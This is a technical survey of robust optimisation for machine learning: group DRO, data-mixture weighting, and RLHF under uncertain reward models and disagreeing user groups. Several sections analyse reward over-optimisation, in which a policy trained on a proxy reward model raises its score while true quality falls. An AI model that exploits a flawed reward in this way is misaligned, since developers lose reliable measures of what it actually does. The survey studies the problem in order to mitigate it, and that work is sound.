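When a network can't fit every example, training on average loss sacrifices accuracy on rare groups. Group DRO protects those groups but lowers average accuracy by one to three points. Penalizing large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual had a similar effect on the two image datasets but didn't help on MultiNLI.

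Even with this penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group $g$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a setting they tuned. This gives more weight to small groups, whose training loss predicts their test loss less reliably. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

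Group DRO requires the designers to know which feature is misleading and to label every training example by group. It does not protect against misleading features they haven't thought of.

Sampling all the groups equally often is a simpler alternative to group DRO. After tuning, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. If the loss is convex, the DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the examples. This result doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Sagawa and colleagues give a small non-convex example where DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every fixed weighting results in a worst-case loss of 1.0.

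### Choosing the training text for a language model

Developers of language models nevertheless need fixed weights, because they have to decide how much web text, code and other material to train on. The loss on each *token*, a word or piece of a word, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Some text is inherently hard to predict, so plain group DRO could concentrate on the least predictable source, as DRO did with group A.

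Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, avoided this by subtracting the loss of a reference model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of sources.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, while an adversary gives more weight to sources where the proxy's loss is furthest above the reference model's.
3. Discard the proxy, average the adversary's weights over the whole of step 2, and train the full-size model in the ordinary way on text sampled with those weights.

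With $\ell_i$ as the average loss per token on source $i$, the objective in step 2 is

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i \big[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\text{ref})\big]$$

The bracketed term is the *excess loss*. It equals the proxy's regret minus the reference model's regret, so it underestimates the proxy's regret wherever the reference model is poor. PAIRED also underestimates regret when its antagonist is weak.

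The adversary's updates also set any negative excess loss on a single token to zero. If the proxy's loss is 1 lower than the reference's on one token and 1 higher on the next, the true average excess is 0, but the average used in the update is 0.5. Some unpredictability can therefore still affect the weights.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the source weights for training one with 8 billion. On the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, the method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61%. Compared with the default weights, the large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, and its average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. In a test with smaller models, weighting sources by the proxy model's loss without subtracting the reference model's loss gave lower accuracy.

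These gains don't show that the minimax training worked. A proxy with a billion parameters had higher loss on all 22 sources than a same-sized model trained normally on the reference model's mixture. Copying the reference model would have given zero excess loss on every source, so the proxy was far from optimal for its own objective. The mixture weights from its training still improved a new model of that size on 19 of the 22 sources. The new model was trained to minimize average loss over a fixed mixture, so it has no worst-case guarantee either.

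### Later tests of the DoReMi weights

Other researchers have found smaller and less reliable gains. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained billion-parameter models on different mixtures of the Pile. DoReMi's published weights gave an average score of 46.8 over 14 tasks, compared with 45.1 for the default weights, but training only on web text also scored 46.8. Their own method, which trains hundreds of tiny models on different mixtures and uses regression to predict the best mixture, scored 47.3 with about a tenth of DoReMi's computation. The comparison may understate DoReMi's performance, because five of the sources were no longer available and the researchers rescaled its weights to fit the other 17.

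Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, ran DoReMi on six combinations of sources and compared it with using equal amounts of each source. They measured the average perplexity across sources, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token. DoReMi did better on three combinations and worse on the other three. Its worst result was on a mixture of web text, code and Wikipedia, where its perplexity was 6.9 points higher. Their analysis suggests that the problem is the update rule, which in effect assumes that training on one source reduces loss only on that source.

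The choice of reference mixture doesn't seem to explain the weak results. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) tested DoReMi with three different reference mixtures on a newer collection of text. All three did worse than a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources, with a limit on how often any text repeats. This was true both when text was plentiful and when the models had to reuse it.

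All these comparisons measure average performance, whereas DoReMi's objective concerns the source with the largest excess loss. They test whether the weights are useful in practice, but not whether they protect that source. Developers may care mainly about the average. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), for example, used an expected-value objective for the open language model Olmo 3. The researchers trained small models on many data mixtures, then used regression to find the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over a set of tasks.

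## Training a language model on an uncertain reward model

The text a language model trains on determines what it learns to predict. Developers then usually train it further to give responses that people like. The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. It gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $\hat r(x,y)$. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))})$.
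3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses score higher.

The language model is the policy. Developers can see the prompt but can only estimate the reward function that describes what people want, so the uncertainty set here contains reward functions.

The last step often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

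The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's responses.

### Rising scores and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains on an imperfect reward model. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels and then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, an effect called *reward over-optimisation*.

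It also happens without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting point at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for values up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

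The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses this solution to calculate how much true reward a policy loses because of errors in the proxy. If the proxy overrates a response by $N$, the solution multiplies that response's weight by $e^{N/\lambda}$, so a weaker penalty makes the same error far more damaging. For an error of 1, the factor is 2.7 when $\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 when $\lambda=0.1$.

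Training methods may not reach this solution. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three standard methods achieved substantially less reward than the best attainable at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n came close, but at high divergences it needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simple model with independent, normally distributed rewards, the average gain in true reward is at most

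$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, because raising $K$ much above the logarithm cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold score grew about as predicted, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

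### Low error with high regret

Developers can estimate a reward model's error by testing it on data it was not trained on. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that a sufficiently low expected error ensures low worst-case regret under the true reward. But for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still produce a policy with high regret. The paper calls this an *error-regret mismatch*.

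Suppose a bad response accounts for one in 1,000 responses in the test data, and the reward model overrates it by 1, enough to give it the highest score. If all the other scores are right, the average error is 0.001, yet a policy that maximises the score gives the bad response every time. Requiring an average error below 0.001 would rule this out, but would still allow the same mistake about a response that accounts for one in a million.

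The mismatch arises mainly because optimisation changes the policy's responses, so a test on the old responses may reveal little about the new ones. The paper shows that similar problems persist when training includes the kind of penalty used in RLHF.

### Three ways to use an estimated reward

Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 0.51, which could be wrong by up to 1 in either direction, and response B has a reward of exactly 0.5. A policy that maximises estimated reward always gives A, while one that maximises worst-case reward always gives B, because A's reward could be as low as −0.49.

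Minimising worst-case regret leads to a policy that mixes A and B. Always giving A risks a regret of 0.99, and always giving B risks 1.01. Giving A with probability 0.505 and B otherwise reduces the worst-case regret to about 0.5. Mixing makes sense if missing a much better response is as bad as giving a much worse one. If A might be dangerous medical advice, developers would presumably prefer B.

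*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a similar pair of actions to argue for pessimism. It points out that direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it also treats an estimate as the truth.

### The regret rule for a single prompt

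Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out the regret rule for language models. They start with distributions over reward functions, because users want different things, but a policy's value depends only on the average reward function. This removes any disagreement between groups of users from the problem. For a prompt with $n$ possible responses, the uncertainty set then contains every list of rewards $s$ with

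$$\sum_{i=1}^n |s_i - \hat r_i| \le \delta$$

The budget $\delta$ is the total error allowed across all responses.

To find the worst regret of a policy that gives response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, suppose response $i$ turns out to be the best one. Raising its reward by 1 raises the benchmark by 1 and the policy's value by $\pi_i$, so regret grows by $1-\pi_i$. Lowering the reward of another response $j$ by 1 adds only $\pi_j$, which cannot be more than $1-\pi_i$. The adversary therefore does best to spend the whole budget on response $i$, and the worst regret is

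$$\max_i\big[\hat r_i + \delta(1-\pi_i)\big] - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j$$

The adversary picks a response that the policy seldom gives but that has a high estimated reward. It does not need to search, unlike the adversary in the mazes, which had to find bad levels by training or sampling.

The best policy gives each of the most threatening responses probability $(\hat r_i - t)/\delta$, which reduces $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ to a common threshold $t$ for all of them. Responses with estimated rewards below the threshold get no probability. Wang and colleagues call this *water-filling*. With estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and a budget of $\delta = 1$, the threshold is 0.4 and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If there are many competitors, lowering the threshold can do more harm than good, because it moves probability from the top response to worse ones. The best policy then uses a higher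 threshold and gives the leftover probability to the top response.

The value rule has a simpler adversary, which subtracts the whole budget from the response that the policy gives most often. The worst-case value is $\sum_j \pi_j\hat r_j - \delta\max_i\pi_i$, and some optimal policy always divides its probability equally among a number of top responses. In the example it uses two:

| Rule | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
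|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maximise worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The budget determines how much the regret rule hedges. A budget of 0.2 or less is too small to reverse the order of the top two responses, so the policy always gives the top one. Above 1.4, the policy gives every response some probability, and all three probabilities approach one third as the budget grows.

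### When the ranking is right and when it is wrong

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the value rule if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong. The value rule spreads probability evenly over the responses it chooses. The regret rule chooses no more responses than the value rule and gives higher-ranked ones at least as much probability as lower-ranked ones. For any $j$, the regret rule therefore gives the top $j$ responses at least as much total probability as the value rule does, which cannot lower the true reward when the ranking is correct.

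But if the ranking is right, trusting the estimate is better still, since it always gives the best response. The theorem compares two ways of hedging in a case where no hedging is necessary. The next table gives the true value of each policy in the example under three possible true rewards, all within the budget:

| Rule | Estimate correct | Top two swapped | Top response worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
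| Trust the estimate | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Maximise worst-case value | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

When the ranking is wrong, the value rule can do better than the regret rule. The last column most resembles over-optimisation, where the response with the highest score is actually bad. The regret rule's guarantee still holds there, because its regret is 0.48.

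In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues account for how well the reward model's training data cover each response. Their regret bound for the value rule depends on how well the data cover the truly best policy. Their bound for the regret rule depends on the difference between that policy and every other policy that might be best. They argue that this difference can be small because similar policies share much of their behaviour.

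The bounds for the two rules can differ greatly. Suppose the best response makes up 50% of the data and a plausible rival makes up 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is the allowed average error, the bound is $4\varepsilon$ for the value rule and $200\varepsilon$ for the regret rule. The value rule can therefore have the stronger guarantee when the best response is common in the data and the uncertainty is about a rare one.

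### From the theorem to the training algorithm

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues approximated the solution. They started from *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Their algorithm adds a bonus to some scores before this comparison. In the exact theory, the bonus equals the whole budget and goes to the one response whose score the adversary would raise.

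Sampling makes that response hard to find, because the adversary looks for responses that the policy seldom gives, and a sample is most likely to miss those. The experiments used groups of 16 responses, and a response with a probability of 1% appears in a group of that size only about 15% of the time. The sampler also left out the least likely words at each step, so some responses could never appear.

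The preferred version of the algorithm divides the bonus among the responses in proportion to $e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$ instead of giving it all to one. This replaces the maximum in the objective with a smooth approximation that a program can estimate from samples. The resulting error is at most $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With $\tau=2$, as in the experiments, responses of up to 128 tokens and a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, that bound is about 2,900. The policies in the experiments gained less than 3 points of reward, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful about them.

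Estimating the smooth version from samples adds a further error. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on this error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. But for a quantity between 0 and 1, with 16 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 1.48, which is more than the quantity's whole range.

The probability of any particular long response is tiny, so the algorithm divides each probability by the total for its group. A response's rescaled probability then depends on which other responses were sampled with it. Rescaling can also nearly eliminate the bonus. If a group has two responses with equal scores and one is 1,000 times as likely as the other, their bonuses under the published formula add up to less than half a per cent of the budget. Such differences arise easily because small differences per token multiply over a long response. The theory therefore may not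 explain much of what the algorithm does in practice.

The guarantee also requires the reward model's total error to be within the budget. If the reward model is wrong by 1 on average over all $n$ possible responses, the budget must be at least $n$, and the adversary can use all of it on one response. Suppose the average estimated reward is 3 below the highest and less than 1 above the lowest. With a budget of $n$, the exact solution then makes no response more than four times as likely as it would be under uniformly random choice. Most possible texts are gibberish, so this policy would be useless.

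Wang and colleagues avoid this by scaling the budget down to the size of the group and tuning it. In the best version, the budget was ten times the policy's estimated KL divergence from the original model. They justify tying the budget to the divergence with an inequality in which a larger divergence allows a larger average error in the reward, but it also contains a term that nobody can measure. A tuned budget may improve training, but it doesn't ensure that the uncertainty set contains the true reward.

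### Results with a small language model

The main experiment trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on a proxy reward model with 184 million. A separate reward model served as judge and agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs of responses. Each method ran five times. The table gives the highest average improvement in the judge's score that each method reached at any point in training:

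| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret rule, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Regret rule, whole bonus to one sampled response | 1.17 |
| Average of five reward models, minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 |
| Value rule (DRO) | 0.79 |

DRO here takes the worst case over reward functions instead of data distributions. PPO and GRPO, which optimize the proxy reward as if it were correct, both did much better than DRO. The regret rule did best in its smooth form. The version that gives the whole bonus to one response is closest to the exact theory, but it did worse than ordinary GRPO.

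The judge influenced the results even though it never supplied rewards during policy training. It labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, helped to set the initial budget and guided the choice of settings. For the winning version, the search covered five rates of budget growth and four values of $\tau$, settings that GRPO doesn't have. The judge also identified each method's peak. Developers without such a judge would not know when to stop training, and the regret rule's policy can also get worse if it moves too far from the original model.

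When Wang and colleagues used a proxy that agreed with the judge 95.2% of the time, the methods gave similar results. The regret rule therefore seems most useful when the proxy is informative but noticeably wrong. The judge was a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the responses.

The adversary chooses the worst reward function for each prompt, but the objective averages the resulting regrets over all prompts, so a low value does not rule out high regret on a rare prompt. If the policy could be chosen separately for each prompt, minimising this average would also minimise the worst-case regret on each one. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training can leave regret high on a rare prompt when doing so allows small improvements on common ones.

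The test had the same limitation because it reported average scores on 512 prompts. A kind of prompt that occurs once in 1,000 would have only about a 40% chance of appearing among them.

### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

Another approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on human preferences. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, as the policy moved towards the preferences of the reward model it trained on.

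Combining five reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it did not help with errors that all five shared. For example, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as more independently trained reward models are averaged, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all such models, which still contains any error they share. An ensemble is therefore a poor uncertainty set when the true reward lies outside the range of its members' scores.

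Taking the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than taking the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation. One weakness of the lowest-score rule is that it lets the adversary choose a different reward model for each response, much as a rectangular adversary chooses dynamics separately for each state. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0.3, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0.3. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 0.3, so the rule selects C, which earns 0.3 under either model, although choosing between A and B by coin toss would earn 0.5 on average.

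Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived several of these rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable $r$ with distribution $p$. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution but must pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

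A very large $\beta$ keeps the distribution from changing much, so $\tilde r$ is close to the average reward. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest possible reward. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\tilde r = \mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where the subtracted term is the penalty for disagreement used in earlier work.

Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. The average is 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the normal approximation gives 0.71. With $\beta=0.1$, they give 0.16 and −0.09, so the approximation falls below the lowest score any model gave. With only five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

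The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but not how to obtain a distribution that reflects the real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual training loss treats slight and strong preferences the same, which makes the estimates less reliable. For simplicity, they also set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the weight on the policy's own KL penalty. These rules all concern worst-case value, so none minimises regret.

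### Asking people the right questions

Developers can also reduce the uncertainty by collecting more comparisons, using regret to choose which ones. Boutilier and colleagues developed minimax-regret methods for this in 2004. In these methods, a program keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far and finds the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If that regret is still too large, the program presents another question. Questions that could not change the decision much have low priority, even if their answers are very uncertain.

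This gives a guarantee once the questions end, but it does not limit in advance how many will be needed, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out. The guarantee also may not hold for a new set of options. If all the available policies treat patients' ages the same way, the program can reach zero regret without learning how much people care about age. It may then choose badly when someone proposes a policy that treats age differently.

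Considering every possible direction of preference avoids this problem. Let $u$ be a list of true weights on the features of an outcome and $\hat u$ the estimate, both scaled to length 1. If the best option for any set of weights is the option pointing in the same direction, the regret from using $\hat u$ is

$$1-u\cdot\hat u = \tfrac12\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2$$

so reducing the worst regret to $\varepsilon^2/2$ ensures that the weights are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. This requires learning all the weights, including those that don't affect the current decision.

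*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) used regret to choose questions about how a robot should move. In simulations, this improved the estimates of preferences faster than choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the preference weights, and the questions were easier to answer. The simulations did not include real users, and preferences about a few features of a robot's path are much simpler than people's preferences about text.

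### Regret as a description of what people prefer

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "regret" in a different sense. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. A step that has earned no reward yet may look better than another because it leads towards the right answer.

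Their method therefore assumes that people prefer steps with lower regret. For a step $o$ after context $q$, they define regret as

$$V^{\pi^*}(q) - Q^\mu(q,o)$$

where $V^{\pi^*}(q)$ is the value of continuing optimally from $q$, and $Q^\mu(q,o)$ is the value of taking step $o$ and then continuing with the policy $\mu$ that produced the text. Training uses this definition to interpret comparisons, and it improved results on mathematics and human preference data. But the method has no uncertainty set of reward functions and no adversary that searches one. Minimising regret in this sense doesn't limit how badly the policy can do if the preference model is wrong.

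## Training on the preferences of people who disagree

Users want different things, which would be a problem even if the reward model had no estimation error. In this section, each level is a person or group that the model serves, and the uncertainty set is the list of these people or groups. If the model can't tell who is asking, it has to give everyone the same response or the same random mixture of responses.

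### One response for two groups

Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and the model must choose one of three responses.

| Response | Value to majority | Value to minority | Average | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Maximising the average leads to X, maximin to Z and minimax regret to Y. The minority values no response above 3 points, so X leaves it only 3 points short of its best option, while Z leaves the majority 7 points short.

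Multiplying the minority's values by ten makes Y worth 20 to it and Z worth 30. The average then picks Y, at 10.4. Maximin also picks Y, because the majority is now the worse-off group under both Y and Z, and it gets 8 from Y. Minimax regret picks Z, with a worst regret of 7. All three choices have changed, although everyone still ranks the responses in the same order.

### What comparisons leave unmeasured

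Pairwise comparisons don't determine the scale of a person's utilities. For a person with utilities $u$, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is $\sigma(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)])$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better response. Multiplying $u$ by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten gives the same probabilities. Someone who answers consistently may care a great deal, or may just be good at telling responses apart. To compare two people's utilities, designers have to add an assumption, usually that everyone has the same $\beta$.

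Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of a group's rewards. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that adding a constant to all of a group's rewards for a prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. In the table, adding 5 to the minority's values would switch the maximin choice from Z to Y but leave the other two rules' choices unchanged, as in Milnor's comparison. Minimax regret therefore requires a common scale for the groups, but not a common zero. Maximin requires knowing which group is worse off, and comparisons alone don't contain that information.

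### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model cannot represent groups that disagree. Fitting one model to everyone's comparisons averages the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much feedback each group gave. Their impossibility theorem concerns the *alignment gap*, which is the best objective value attainable for a group minus the value that the trained policy achieves for it. This is the group's regret, with the KL penalty included. For group $u$, they give the lower bound

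$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $c$ depends on the reward features and the training settings. With an 80/20 split, the bound is four times as high for the minority as for the majority. The exact form is doubtful, because their outline of the proof goes through a squared distance between reward functions, which suggests that $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should be squared too.

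Separate reward models would not close the gap either, as long as one policy has to serve everyone. If two groups have different best policies, some of the regret is irreducible, as it was in the T-maze. What the designers can choose is how to divide it. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues has three steps:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best explains that annotator's choices.
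2. Refit each reward model to its own annotators' comparisons, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Train the language model. At each update, find the group with the lowest expected reward and change the policy to raise that group's reward, with a KL penalty.

The last step is maximin, even though the theorem that motivates it is about regret. Maximin compares scores from different reward models, so which group counts as "worst-off" depends on the models' zero points, which the preference comparisons don't determine.

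In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A short positive review suits both groups, so ordinary training can neglect a minority even when its preferences conflict little with the majority's.

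A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The method sorted every user correctly into one of two groups by the fourth round. A single reward model trained on a 10:1 mix of users predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices correctly but only 42.0% of the minority's, worse than guessing. The next table gives each trained model's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4, for three pairs of groups. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 mix.

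| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where its advantage ranges from 0.8 to 8 points. This is weak evidence for the maximin step itself, because the test had only 50 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 7 points. *MPO* (2025) notes that the method also requires several reward models and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

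### Worst-group loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build on direct preference optimisation, whose loss is low when training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Their method adds the user's group to the prompt and minimises the loss $L_g$ of the worst group:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

As in group DRO for image classifiers, an adversary shifts weight towards groups whose accumulated loss is high. (The abbreviation GRPO is confusing, because it also stands for group relative policy optimisation, which is unrelated.)

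The objective is worst-case loss, not worst-case regret, so it is as sensitive to noise as DRO is in prediction. A group that picks between responses at random has an average loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the adversary would put all its weight on that group even if another group had a loss of 0.6 and could reach 0.1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make the same objection in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a regret version, MinMax-DPO, which minimises the largest regret across subgroups.

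Ramesh and colleagues prove that their algorithm's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps if the loss is convex, as it is when only the last layer of a language model is trained. The proof applies to the average of the weights across all training steps, but the published algorithm returns the weights from the final step.

In synthetic tests with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than either ordinary training or reweighting the data by group size. It also had lower regret in the strict sense, which is the reward of the best action minus the reward of the action the policy ranks highest. Its advantage over reweighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size.

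The researchers then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the method lowered the worst country's loss, raised the worst country's accuracy and narrowed the differences between countries. But each training pair used the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. So a country where 51% choose an answer produces the same kind of pair as one where 99% do, and the other 49% have no influence.

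### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether training on comparisons even achieves a high average when people disagree. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same $\beta$. If $U_D(\pi)$ is a policy's average utility in population $D$, and a training method produces the policy $\pi_f$, the method's *distortion* is

$$\sup_D \; \frac{\max_\pi U_D(\pi)}{U_D(\pi_f)}$$

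The numerator is what a designer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of that. Distortion takes the worst case over possible populations, not over the people within one, and measures the shortfall as a ratio instead of a difference. In the opening example, always giving X would have a ratio of 1, the best possible, even though the minority gets nothing.

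Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, which makes $\beta$ about 4.6. Let 18.7% of users value response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The larger group's preferences are ten times weaker, but its members still choose against $a$ 61% of the time. Across all users, every comparison between two responses therefore splits 50–50. No method that uses one comparison per person can identify $a$, even though its average utility is 0.187 and every other response averages 0.081.

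As the weaker preference shrinks towards zero, the ratio in this example approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.34 for $\beta = 4.6$. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less with one comparison per person. With more comparisons per person, a method could look for patterns in each person's answers, but the same limit still holds for the two methods they study:

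| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | exactly the unavoidable amount | the same |
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most the square of the unavoidable amount | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

### Why Nash learning has the better bound

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

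$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The game is symmetric, so the solution wins at least half the time against every other policy.

In one of their examples, there are three responses and three types of people, each with only one firm preference. The first type (30% of the population) prefers response 2 to 1, the second (35%) prefers 1 to 3, and the third (35%) prefers 3 to 2. A reward model ranks response 1 slightly highest, so RLHF always gives it. Nash learning gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. This mixing doesn't amount to protecting minorities, because the adversary is a rival policy and not a group of users. If everyone in the opening example reliably chose the response they valued more, X would win 80% of its comparisons and Nash learning would always give X.

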